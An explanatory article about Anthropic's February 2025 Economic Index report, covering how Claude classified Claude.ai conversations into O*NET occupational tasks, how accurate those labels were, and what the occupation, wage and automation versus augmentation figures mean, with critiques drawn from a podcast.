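# The first Anthropic Economic Index report: "Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?" (February 2025)

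## How did the report turn conversations with Claude into a map of work tasks?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets in which Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, measures what people use Claude for. It began on 10 February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, in which Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude match conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, to entries in a US government list of the tasks that people do in their jobs. They counted the matches to see which tasks, and so which occupations, the chatbot was helping with in December 2024 and January 2025.

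### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology and work often break a job down into tasks, because a machine may take over only some of them. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which of these a computer could do. They argued that the computers of the time could do tasks for which someone could write down explicit rules. They tested this on US data from 1960 to 1998 and found that almost half of the effect they estimated on demand for college-educated workers came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so comparing job titles alone would have missed it.

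Handa and colleagues took their list of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It contains nearly 20,000 short task statements, each belonging to at least one occupation. The number changes as the department updates the database, and the *Task Statements* file in the 2026 release has 18,838 rows. The database has mostly served other purposes. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used* that people have widely used it to help job seekers find suitable work, and that many of its tasks combine several activities, which makes it hard to tell which part of a task applies in a given case. For example, one task covers diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems and also replacing defective components. A chatbot can help with the diagnosis but cannot replace the components.

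Much of the earlier research on AI and jobs either forecast what AI could do or asked people what they did with it. The forecasts estimate "exposure", meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), for instance, used language models to rate individual O\*NET tasks. A correct exposure rating can still be a poor guide to use. Anthropic later gave the example of authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed. Anthropic's researchers thought the rating seemed correct, but they had not observed Claude performing the task. Surveys do measure use, and Bick and colleagues found in August 2024 that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI. But surveys are periodic and depend on what people report. Handa and colleagues wanted to track use task by task as the models changed, and Anthropic had people's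 conversations with Claude to draw on.

### From a message to a task

Anthropic also had a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things about their health, families and employers that they would not want an analyst to read. It addressed this with Clio, a tool that has Claude read the conversations instead (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Claude first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. An algorithm then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and Claude then removes any summary that still contains private information, so analysts see only what remains. For the economic study, Handa and colleagues kept these safeguards but had Claude sort the conversations into existing O\*NET tasks instead of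 groups formed from the conversations themselves.

First, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened each conversation with a yes-or-no question: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" made the screen broad. A conversation about planning one's own meals would pass, because dietitians plan meals for a living. By the authors' later count, 23% of the conversations that passed were not work.

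Claude next had to choose a task for each conversation, but the list of nearly 20,000 task statements was too long for the model to take in at once. Handa and colleagues therefore arranged the tasks in a tree with three levels: 12 very broad tasks at the top, 474 in the middle, and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the base. They built the tree from the bottom up, using Claude for much of the work.

A language model first converted every O\*NET task into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for tasks with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then grouped the tasks into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude read each neighbourhood, along with the nearest tasks outside it, and proposed broader tasks that would cover them. It removed duplicate proposals and then assigned each O\*NET task to the broader task that suited it best. The researchers shuffled the options each time so that their order would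 not bias the choice. Finally, Claude renamed each broader task to fit the tasks assigned to it. Repeating these steps one level up produced the top of the tree.

A formula set the approximate size of each level. If *n<sub>l</sub>* is the number of tasks at level *l*, counting upwards from the base, and the tree has *L* levels, then

*n<sub>l</sub>* / *n<sub>l−1</sub>* = (*n*<sub>top</sub> / *n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup>

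so that the tree narrows by the same factor at every step. With three levels, 12 tasks at the top and 19,530 at the base, the formula puts the middle level at √(12 × 19,530), or about 484, close to the actual 474. The practical result is that Claude chooses from 12 options, then from about 40, then from about 41. It weighs fewer than a hundred options in all, where the full list would have given it 19,530.

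At each level, Claude wrote up to four sentences of notes on the conversation and then copied out the single best-fitting option. Handa and colleagues prompted Claude for the task "performed by the assistant", and Anthropic (2025) likewise described the label as the AI's role in the conversation when it announced the results. The label does not identify the user's job, which Claude had no reliable way of knowing. Handa and colleagues also tried letting Claude choose up to three tasks per conversation, but kept to one because the results were qualitatively similar.

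Claude only moves down the task hierarchy, so a wrong choice at the top puts the right task out of reach. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a different method to match chats to the same database. A language model summarises each chat as a single request, and a search then finds the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning to that summary.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a game keeps crashing because the computer has only eight gigabytes of memory. Claude assigns the conversation to the O\*NET task of modifying software to improve its performance and adapt it to new hardware. That task belongs to a computing occupation in the category "Computer and Mathematical", so the complaint about a game counts toward the total for computer work.

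Seth Benzell objected to this case in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, the podcast he hosts with fellow economist Andrey Fradkin. He argued that the user was clearly not a programmer, just someone playing a video game, and the label looked to him like a misclassification. Under the rule in the prompt, the user's occupation doesn't matter, but the label is still a loose fit. Helping someone whose computer is short of memory is closer to technical support than to modifying software, and the O\*NET task about diagnosing hardware and software problems would arguably have been better. If Claude had chosen that task, the conversation would have counted towards a different task and probably a different occupation, but the same broad category.

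### From tasks to occupations

Clio then counted the conversations for each task. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts to protect privacy and reduce statistical noise. These cutoffs strongly affect any estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks people use Claude for.

Some tasks belong to several occupations. In those cases the authors divided the task's conversations equally among them. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

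| Task (invented) | Conversations | Occupations that share it | Each occupation receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors in software | 90 | Programmers, web developers, software testers | 30 |
| Write instructions for users | 40 | Programmers, technical writers | 20 |
| Test circuit boards | 12 | Electronics technicians | Nothing (below the minimum) |

Programmers end up with 50 conversations, web developers and software testers with 30 each, and technical writers with 20. The total is 130, which matches the number of conversations in the two tasks that passed the minimum, so no conversation is counted twice. But the equal split is a convention that ignores how many people work in each occupation and how likely they are to use a chatbot. An occupation with two million workers receives the same share of a shared task as one with twenty thousand. This affects the totals for broad categories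 less, because occupations that share a task often belong to the same category.

Counting conversations could also overstate the share of occupations whose work is split across many short chats. A programmer might open ten chats to fix one bug, while a lawyer might use one for a whole task. Handa and colleagues checked this by counting accounts instead of conversations, and the distribution across occupational categories barely changed.

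### Which conversations

The results for tasks and occupations are based on one million conversations. The figure of "over four million" in the paper's abstract covers several analyses.

| Analysis | Conversations | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations | 1 million | 16–23 December 2024 |
| Wages and barriers to entry | 1 million | 16–23 December 2024 |
| Automation and augmentation | 1 million | 16–23 December 2024 |
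| Skills | 500,000 | 10–17 January 2025 |
| Comparison of Claude models | 1 million | 15 December 2024–4 January 2025 |
| Repeat analysis from clusters | About 2.8 million | 28 November–18 December 2024 |

The first five rows add up to 4.5 million, but they appear to count some conversations more than once, since the first three share a week and the wage analysis reuses the counts for each occupation. All the conversations came from the Free and Pro plans, which individuals use. The report excluded the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

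The map of tasks describes individual users of one company's website, Claude.ai, during the week before Christmas 2024. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that this week may not represent longer periods on the site, and they think other companies' users and Claude's API customers quite likely differ in important ways.

### How good are the labels?

To test whether Claude had put conversations under the right tasks, Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand, following the path Claude had taken through the tree. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O\*NET tasks. This decline would be expected as the options become more specific, and they add that O\*NET does not contain every task in the economy, so some conversations have no correct label. They also ran a separate check of 150 conversations on the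 labels for automation and augmentation.

Benzell thought 150 cases was a small sample for four million conversations, but it is enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate. If 129 of the 150 labels are acceptable, the true share of acceptable labels is probably between about 80% and 91%, and that range depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of conversations. The sample is too small to show how accurate the labels are for any particular task, especially a rare one. Fradkin shared this concern. He doubted that Claude was mislabeling programming very often, but he was less sure about the minor tasks.

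The arithmetic also holds only if the 150 conversations resemble the rest, and they may not. Handa and colleagues drew them from conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows its researchers to read those. They acknowledge that people who send feedback probably use Claude somewhat differently, but they considered these conversations a better test than any public dataset. Fradkin guessed that they would also cite privacy in response to the complaint about numbers, since they might not have felt comfortable showing users' conversations to outside raters. Privacy was also an obstacle for *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of conversations with its Copilot chatbot, where three of the authors did the labelling themselves because the data were too sensitive for anyone else to see.

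Another objection is that the raters could see Claude's label and only had to decide whether it was acceptable. A plausible label is easy to accept, even for someone who would have chosen a different one on their own. Privacy is a weaker answer to this objection, because Anthropic's staff were already reading these conversations and could have written down their own labels before looking at Claude's.

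Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used*, ran a check of that stricter kind. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a model to classify 177,436 software tools that let AI agents do things like search a database or send an email. The categories formed a tree based on the one from the February 2025 report. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning then classified samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers, choosing only among the 12 top-level categories. They agreed with the model on 74% of tools and 78% of "servers", the packages in which developers publish the tools. Stein considered the lower levels less reliable and based the study's conclusions on broader groups.

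The gap between 95.3% and these figures does not measure undetected error in Anthropic's labels, because Stein's raters classified tools rather than conversations, and Stein used a later version of Claude and built the tree somewhat differently. A blind comparison also counts two different labels as a failure even when both are equally defensible, which seems to happen often. For servers, Stein's raters scored only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In the Microsoft study, which used real conversations, the three authors compared their labels on 100 of them, and each pair's agreement on what the user was trying to do was between 0.41 and 0.58 on a similar scale. These results don't justify a correction to the 86%, but a blind check of the 2025 labels would very probably have produced lower figures.

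Handa and colleagues offer two further pieces of support. The first is an earlier test in which Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio recovered the right categories for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations. That test did not involve O\*NET tasks, so it is only indirect evidence here. The second is more informative. Handa and colleagues repeated the analysis, but this time they had Clio group about 2.8 million conversations by what the user was asking for, then assigned whole groups rather than single conversations to O\*NET tasks. They also did not screen for occupational relevance. If the method is sound, the two analyses should give similar totals.

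The two sets of results agreed closely for broad occupational categories. The lowest Pearson correlation between them, across all the group sizes the authors tried, was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the figures rise and fall exactly in line. The lowest was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The two sets agreed even less on the ranking of tasks from most to least common, with a rank correlation as low as 0.22. Handa and colleagues attribute this largely to O\*NET, which lists many tasks that are nearly the same. For example, troubleshooting a system and performing "initial debugging procedures" are separate entries, and a conversation could reasonably go under either. Confusion between two such tasks disappears once both are added into the same category, so the figure for computer work as a whole is much more trustworthy than the figure for any one task within it. However,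 both methods relied on Claude and on the same tree, so a mistake that Claude makes consistently would appear in both sets of results without lowering the correlations.

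## Which kinds of work was Claude used for, and how far do the figures reach?

Software work was by far the most common use. In the sample from the week before Christmas 2024, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of American workers. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came next at 10.3%, mostly for help with writing and editing. The two categories add up to 47.5%, consistent with the paper's statement that software development and writing account for nearly half of use. Anthropic's announcement lists each category's share of conversations beside its share of the US workforce, and the last column here gives the ratio of the two.

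| Occupational category | Claude conversations | US workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% | 10.9 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10.3% | 1.4% | 7.4 |
| Office and administrative support | 7.9% | 12.2% | 0.65 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.3% | 9.1% | 0.03 |

Education and library tasks made up another 9.3%, science 6.4%, and business and finance 5.9%. Farming had the smallest share of conversations, but it employs very few people. Transport tasks were much rarer than farming tasks relative to the number of workers.

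On the podcast Justified Posteriors, Benzell and Fradkin were surprised by the low figure for office work, since filling in forms and expense reports looks easy for a chatbot. Fradkin suspected that many employers restrict chatbot use, like the hospital where his mother works. Another likely reason is that the sample left out business traffic. Companies were doing some of this work through the API, where office and administrative tasks made up 15% of use in November 2025, against 8% on Claude.ai, according to the fourth Index report (Anthropic, 2026).

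Computing's share of Claude.ai use rose to 40% in March 2025 but has since fallen. It was 34% in November, while education had climbed from 9% to 15%. The March 2026 report put computing at 35% for February (Anthropic, 2026). The next report, on data from the spring of 2026, gives roughly 30% of Claude usage, though Anthropic had by then changed how it collects the data. Some of the coding had moved from the chat website to the API, which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses.

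### Skills, pay and training

O\*NET also lists 35 occupational skills. Handa and colleagues had Claude mark every skill that its answers displayed in 500,000 conversations. Critical thinking, active listening, reading comprehension, writing and programming ranked high, while installation, equipment maintenance and repairing ranked lowest. The researchers discount active listening because Claude habitually rephrases what users write and asks them clarifying questions. A high rank means only that a skill often appeared in the answers, not that users wanted it or that Claude was good at it.

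Benzell was struck by how seldom managerial skills, such as managing staff, time or money, appeared. A later survey of Claude users suggests that managers used Claude, but for other things. Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of respondents in 2026, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

Handa and colleagues also plotted each occupation's share of conversations against its median wage. Use peaked in the upper quarter of wages, among occupations such as computer programmers and web developers. It was low at both ends of the wage range, for example among waiters and anaesthesiologists. A few software occupations account for much of the peak, and the plot does not adjust for how many people work in each occupation. There are few anaesthesiologists, so their tasks would make up a tiny share of conversations even if they all used Claude daily.

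The results for job preparation have a similar shape. O\*NET places occupations in five "Job Zones" according to the education, experience and training they need:

| Job Zone | Preparation | Conversations | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | 0.23% | 0.57% | 0.40 |
| 2 | Some | 9.40% | 12.06% | 0.78 |
| 3 | Medium | 16.50% | 17.63% | 0.94 |
| 4 | Considerable, usually a bachelor's degree | 54.45% | 36.33% | 1.50 |
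| 5 | Extensive, usually an advanced degree | 19.43% | 33.41% | 0.58 |

The paper describes the baseline for the Zone 5 ratio as a percentage of occupations. It can't be a percentage of workers, because far fewer than a third of Americans work in jobs that normally require an advanced degree. Those jobs' 19.43% share of conversations is probably larger than their share of the workforce, so the finding that highly trained occupations are underrepresented depends on the choice of baseline.

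### What "36% of occupations" means

Handa and colleagues then measured depth of use, the share of each occupation's listed tasks that appeared in the data.

| Share of tasks in the data | Occupations | Example | Tasks that appeared | Tasks that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | About 57% | None given | | |
| At least 25% | About 36% | Physical therapists | Research, patient education | Hands-on treatment |
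| At least 50% | About 11% | Marketing managers | Market research, strategy | Coordinating trade shows |
| At least 75% | About 4% | Foreign language and literature teachers | Planning course content | Keeping student records |

The best-known of these figures is the share of occupations, about 36%, in which at least a quarter of the listed tasks each came up in 15 or more conversations, from five or more accounts, in a one-week sample of a million conversations.

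The figure counts every occupation once, however many people it employs, so it is not a share of workers. It is also not a share of working time, because a task that fills half the day counts the same as one that comes up twice a year. The people who do the job may not have been involved at all. For example, fifteen conversations in which students asked about research on exercise could be enough for one of the physical therapists' tasks to be counted.

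How O\*NET divides up the labour market also affects the result. It lists college teachers of different subjects as more than thirty separate occupations, many of which have the same tasks. When enough people ask Claude for help planning a course, the depth of use rises in many of these occupations at once.

### Is fifteen conversations enough?

Benzell doubted that 15 conversations were enough to count a task as used, given that 14% of the labels were wrong. Fradkin wanted to see the results with a minimum of 100 or 1,000 conversations.

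If Claude mislabelled 14% of a million conversations, it made 140,000 errors. Spread evenly over the 19,530 tasks, they would average about seven per task, roughly half the minimum of 15. Fewer than 1% of tasks, or about 140, would still reach 15 by chance. But if the errors fell on only 5,000 tasks, each would receive 28 on average, and nearly all would reach the minimum even if nobody had used Claude for them.

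The second case may be closer to the truth, because Claude is most likely to confuse similar tasks, so its errors will be concentrated in tasks that resemble popular ones. If Claude assigns just 0.03% of a popular task's 50,000 conversations to a similar but rare task, the rare task reaches the minimum.

But the calculation leaves out several things that work the other way. Errors also take conversations away from tasks that people did bring to Claude, which may push some of those tasks below the minimum. Confusing two near-identical tasks in the same occupation may leave that occupation's depth of use unchanged. The five-account rule prevents one person's unusual habits from qualifying a task. And the 14% is an average that may not hold for rare tasks. So it's unclear whether errors raise or lower the 36%, though the tasks just above the minimum are the least reliable part of it.

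Fradkin suggested varying the minimum, which would show how much this matters, but Handa and colleagues report depth of use for only one minimum. Such results can be sensitive to the choice. In a later calculation, Anthropic estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. Including every task with at least 15 raised the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic attributed this "mechanical increase" to the larger set of tasks.

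Benzell also pointed out that some of the 15 conversations could come from people who tried something, found that it didn't work and gave up. The February 2025 report had no measure of success, so its figures for depth of use include failed attempts. Anthropic later had Claude judge whether it had completed what users asked, and Claude judged that it had in 67% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025.

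### From 36% to 49%

In January 2026 Anthropic raised the figure to 49%. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, reported that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. That wording describes what AI can do, although the figures record what people did with it. It also wrongly implies that the two numbers measure the same thing at different times. Anthropic (2026) explains in its summary of the January report that it reached 49% by "pooling data across reports".

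A task now counts if it appeared in any of the samples so far. This pooled figure can't fall as Anthropic adds samples, and it can rise even when people's use of Claude stays the same. For example, if people bring a task to Claude at a steady rate of 12 conversations per million, random variation will raise the count to 15 or more in about 23% of samples. The chance of this happening at least once in four samples, one for each report up to January 2026, is about 64%.

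Some of the rise from 36% to 49% therefore comes from looking more often. The rest may be real growth, but the January report gives no figure for November 2025 alone that would separate the two. Anthropic had also switched to newer Claude models for the labelling, which can change the results slightly.

The pooled figure then stayed at about 49% when Anthropic added the February 2026 sample, because almost all the tasks in that sample had appeared in earlier ones. Repeated sampling had probably found most of the tasks that people bring to Claude.ai often enough to be counted. The report on spring 2026 gives no new figure, and in mid-November Anthropic's data page for the Index still showed 26 June 2026 as its last update.

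### Work and value

The 23% of conversations that were not work count against Handa and colleagues' claim that their method reveals uses of AI as they "naturally occur in the workplace". The other 77% included conversations that Claude rated only "possibly work". Coursework accounted for 5% to 10%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined it.

Later reports classify use differently and don't apply the same filter. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal purposes. By February 2026, coursework had fallen to 12%, partly because of school holidays, and personal use had risen to 42%.

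Benzell thought the paper should have dropped the word "economic" from its title. He counts an activity as economic if it is part of a market or if someone makes something for their own use, as Robinson Crusoe did. The player with the crashing game was doing neither, and Benzell described him as troubleshooting his own consumption.

The authors answer that an amateur's question can still concern a professional's task. Planning a trip, for example, is a travel agent's work, and travel agents could be affected if enough people do it with a chatbot. Fradkin made a similar point with an example he credits to the economist Hal Varian: people who once hired someone to repair an appliance now watch a YouTube video and do it themselves.

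Personal conversations are worth keeping in the data because they may show where chatbots compete with paid services. But they aren't evidence that travel agents, for example, have adopted AI, which is what many readers would take "occupations using AI" to mean.

The number of conversations is also a poor measure of their value. Fradkin remarked that one medical question could be worth more than everything else he had asked Claude. Some tasks account for few conversations because people seldom need to do them. Even if someone consulted a chatbot every time an appliance broke, repairs would be a tiny fraction of their use.

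Anthropic addressed part of this problem in January 2026 with a measure it calls "effective AI coverage", meaning the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective coverage = sum over tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

Tasks that do not appear in the data add nothing to an occupation's score. Data entry workers have only two of their nine tasks in the data, but they score near the top because one of these, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists score lower than they would if all tasks took equal time, although half of their tasks appear, because their laboratory work is missing. The score accounts for how long tasks take, but it treats an hour spent on one task as equal to an hour on any other, regardless of what the results are worth.

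### Other chatbots, other users

Anthropic markets Claude as a coding model and says in its announcement that coding is probably overrepresented in the sample for this reason. It does not claim that the sample represents AI use in general.

The kind of work people did varied with the Claude model they used. In a sample split almost evenly between two models, people used Claude 3 Opus more for creative and educational work and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more for programming. By February 2026 the pattern had reversed for newer Opus and Sonnet models. Among paying users, Anthropic found that Opus handled 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. If people choose between Claude models by task, they probably choose between companies' chatbots that way too, so the mix of work on any one chatbot partly reflects what it is known for.

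Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned computer programming. By mid-2025 more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, and writing was the most common use among those that did. The study sorted messages by what the user wanted, while Anthropic's "Computer and Mathematical" category is a group of occupations whose tasks also include fixing network problems and analyzing data. Even so, the gap between 4.2% for ChatGPT and 37.2% for Claude is too large to be mainly a matter of definitions.

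Microsoft's study of Copilot, *Working with AI*, used O\*NET's broader "work activities" instead of individual tasks, and separated what the user wanted from what the AI did. Users most often wanted help gathering information and writing. The researchers also scored occupations by how well AI could help with their activities, and computing, office support and sales were among the high-scoring groups. Office work ranks near the top in Microsoft's study but is underrepresented in Anthropic's. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's share reflects only how often people asked, while Microsoft's score also reflects how well Copilot did and how much of each activity it could cover.

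All three companies find that people use AI a great deal for writing. The dominance of programming is much more specific to Claude, so the 37.2% figure does not apply to chatbots in general.

### Against the forecasts

Eloundou and colleagues had predicted that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of US workers. Handa and colleagues found that about 57% of occupations had at least 10% of their tasks in the data, which they describe as "lower than predicted but potentially trending toward their forecast".

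Even if the forecast were exactly right, there would be no reason to expect 80% here, because the two figures measure different things. The forecast's 80% is a share of workers, while the 57% is a share of occupations. Without weighting occupations by employment, nobody can tell whether 57% of occupations means more or less than 57% of workers. The forecast also covered what people could do with language models in general, whereas the 57% covers what individual users did on one website in one week. A larger sample would probably have raised the 57% with no change in behaviour.

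"Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?" also contrasts the 36% with a forecast, which it attributes to Eloundou and colleagues, that language models could one day automate around half of all tasks. Eloundou and colleagues actually rated whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, which need not mean automating it. The 36% is a share of occupations that pass a threshold, so it isn't comparable with a share of all tasks. A closer match is the appendix's finding that fewer than 20% of O\*NET's tasks appeared in the data at all.

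The comparison with Michael Webb's 2019 forecast has similar problems. Webb compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions and found the highest exposure around the 90th percentile of wages, while use of Claude peaked somewhat lower. Handa and colleagues suggest that costs, regulation and slow-moving organisations may be holding back adoption in the best-paid occupations. That may be true, but Webb studied AI patents from before the era of chatbots, and Claude.ai produced only text. His measure also describes each occupation's tasks, whereas a share of conversations depends on how many people do those tasks and how often they ask for help.

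In 2026, Anthropic made a fairer comparison by asking Claude users what share of their own work AI could do and checking the answers against other measures for the same occupations. The answers were higher than the share of tasks observed in Claude's data and lower than the theoretical exposure. Anthropic notes that not everyone does every task in their occupation, and that the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than others do.

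## Were people handing tasks to Claude or working on them with it?

One person might paste notes into Claude and ask for a finished report, while another might draft the same report with Claude paragraph by paragraph. To see which approach was more common, Handa and colleagues had Claude sort conversations from the week before Christmas 2024 into five "collaboration patterns". They counted two of these as automation and three as augmentation. The examples here come from their paper, and the shares of conversations come from Anthropic's announcement.

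| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Counted as | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little further exchange | Format technical documentation in Markdown | Automation | 27.8% |
| Feedback loop | Reports results back to Claude until the task is done | Fix an error in a Python script, then the next error | Automation | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | Refines Claude's output over several messages | Draft a marketing strategy, then add concrete metrics | Augmentation | 31.3% |
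| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Explain how neural networks work | Augmentation | 23.3% |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Check the logic of a database query | Augmentation | 2.8% |

Automation adds up to 42.6% and augmentation to 57.4%, which the paper rounds to 43% and 57%.

Most directive conversations involved writing or producing other content. Business emails and schoolwork, such as geometry problems, were common. The great majority of feedback loops concerned code, with users passing error messages back to Claude. Task iteration often involved web pages, CVs and cover letters. Learning conversations were on subjects as varied as digestive health and microcontrollers, and almost all validation conversations were about translations.

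### What the percentages are shares of

Claude labeled each conversation with the one pattern that appeared most often in it. If someone asked for an explanation, had Claude write some code and then spent six messages refining it, the whole conversation would count as task iteration. Claude was also told to answer "None" "liberally" when it was unsure, because only some conversations would fit a pattern.

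The five published shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the conversations labelled "None". In January 2026 Anthropic restated the result as 41% automation and 56% augmentation, noting that some conversations match none of the patterns. The remaining 3% accounts for the difference from the original figures. That share is small given that Claude, which classified the conversations, was told to use "None" liberally, and it may have assigned a pattern to many doubtful cases.

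These percentages are shares of conversations, although Anthropic's announcement also described them as "57% of tasks being augmented". The same task can be automated in some conversations and augmented in others, because some people have Claude write a cover letter and others refine one with it. Counting by task can reverse the result. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed Claude.ai data from August 2025, when automation led by 49% to 47% among conversations but augmentation was more common in 53% of tasks.

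Handa and colleagues checked 150 of the pattern labels by hand and judged 90.7% of them to be the best choice. This standard is stricter than the "acceptable" they used for task labels, but these conversations also came from users who had sent feedback. If the patterns were as common in the sample as they were overall, only about four of the conversations were validation, too few to test that label.

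Confusing a directive conversation with a feedback loop does not change the totals, since both count as automation, but confusing a feedback loop with task iteration does, because task iteration counts as augmentation. If all the wrong labels were automation that Claude had labeled as augmentation, automation's true share would be about 52%, a majority. Errors probably ran in both directions and partly cancelled out, so a shift that large is unlikely.

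### Where to draw the line

How the patterns are grouped matters more than the labelling errors. On Justified Posteriors, Fradkin said task iteration seemed a lot like a feedback loop, since the user and Claude go back and forth in both. The instructions to Claude separate them by what the user contributes. In a feedback loop the user mainly passes on what happened, such as an error message, while in task iteration the user decides what to improve. This distinction is clear for someone who pastes in errors without reading them, but less clear for a programmer who works out the likely cause before replying.

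Learning is also hard to place. The instructions define it as seeking understanding "rather than direct task completion", so there may be no task for the user and Claude to share. Moving feedback loops to the other side, or leaving learning out, changes the result considerably:

| Grouping | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Feedback loops count as augmentation | 27.8% | 72.2% |
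| Learning left out | 55.5% | 44.5% |

The finding that augmentation was somewhat more common depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the five patterns. The share of each pattern is more informative, because readers can regroup the patterns to suit their own question.

Handa and colleagues also point out that they can't see what happens after a conversation ends. Someone might ask Claude for a complete memo, which counts as automation, and then rewrite much of it in a word processor. They therefore suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than 57%.

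### From a style of conversation to an effect on jobs

Handa and colleagues explain that in economics, automation means technology substituting for human labour, and augmentation means technology complementing it. Claude's labels describe only how a user and a chatbot divide up a conversation. Benzell liked the five patterns but objected "deeply" to calling the two groups automation and augmentation. He thinks automation should mean a technological change that reduces demand for labour, and a machine can take over a task without reducing that demand.

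Fradkin mentioned bank tellers and cash machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 30 branches with ten tellers each, and that cash machines cut the number each branch needs to six. If nothing else changes, the bank goes from 300 tellers to 180. But its branches are now cheaper to run, so it may open more, and with more than 50 branches it would employ more tellers than before, even though the machines have taken over the same task in both cases.

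Benzell accepts that this outcome may be rare. If his own productivity in a job rose tenfold, he would expect to spend fewer hours on it. Fradkin adds that when a technology takes over every task in an occupation, the people who lose that work may not benefit from new demand elsewhere. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper, and on which tasks still need a person. Conversations with Claude contain no information about how much more customers would buy and little about which tasks still need a person.

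The split can mislead even about who did the work. Benzell suggested reading the 57% as conversations to which users brought more of their own thinking. Fradkin doubted that, because a user who asks Claude to format technical documentation has presumably already written it. That conversation counts as delegation, although the user may have done nearly all the work.

The patterns are also hard to combine with occupations, because the user may not work in the occupation matched to the task. When someone asks Claude about a digestive problem, the conversation counts as augmentation because the person is learning, and the task may well be matched to a medical occupation. But if the answer saves the person an appointment, Claude has helped the patient by doing work a doctor would otherwise have done.

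Anthropic's 2026 survey is another reason not to assume that delegation harms the person delegating. The company linked about 9,700 users' answers to samples of their sessions. Users with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. These are only expectations, though, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

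### Why three economists changed the word

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use the split to study employment in occupations where people use AI in different ways. Earlier versions of their paper adopted Anthropic's terms. In August 2026 they replaced "augmentation" with "complementary usage", because economists who study growth already use "labour-augmenting" in a formal sense. In a standard model,

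*Y* = *F*(*K*, *A* × *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the effective labour each worker supplies. A labour-augmenting technology raises *A*. If *A* doubles, 50 workers supply as much effective labour as 100 did before. An employer could keep all 100 and produce more, or keep 50 and produce the same amount, so a technology can be labour-augmenting in this sense and still reduce employment.

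Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "complementary" to describe AI that works alongside people instead of substituting for them, which is the relationship they want to examine. They kept the word "automation" and still use Anthropic's original labels in their tables and figures. The new term makes the hypothesis clearer, but the evidence for it is still Claude's judgement of how a conversation went. They also note that in the occupations with the lowest augmentation shares, Claude use is very rare and a large part of it fits neither category. A low share there may be weak evidence of how people in those jobs work with AI.

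The split can still show how far people stay involved in what Claude does. Fradkin thought it would be useful to know when a chatbot can finish a task in one attempt without a "human in the loop", provided there was also a measure of success. Anthropic introduced both a measure of success and a rating of how much decision-making users left to Claude. This rating differs from automation. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide.

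A high automation share doesn't mean that AI completes that much of the work. In November 2025 about three-quarters of API use counted as automation, but Claude judged only 49% of API tasks successful, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic sees each API request on its own, without any later corrections.

### The split since the first report

Later reports give the shares of all conversations, including those that fit no pattern, so the first row below uses Anthropic's restated figures.

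| Claude.ai data | Automation | Augmentation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
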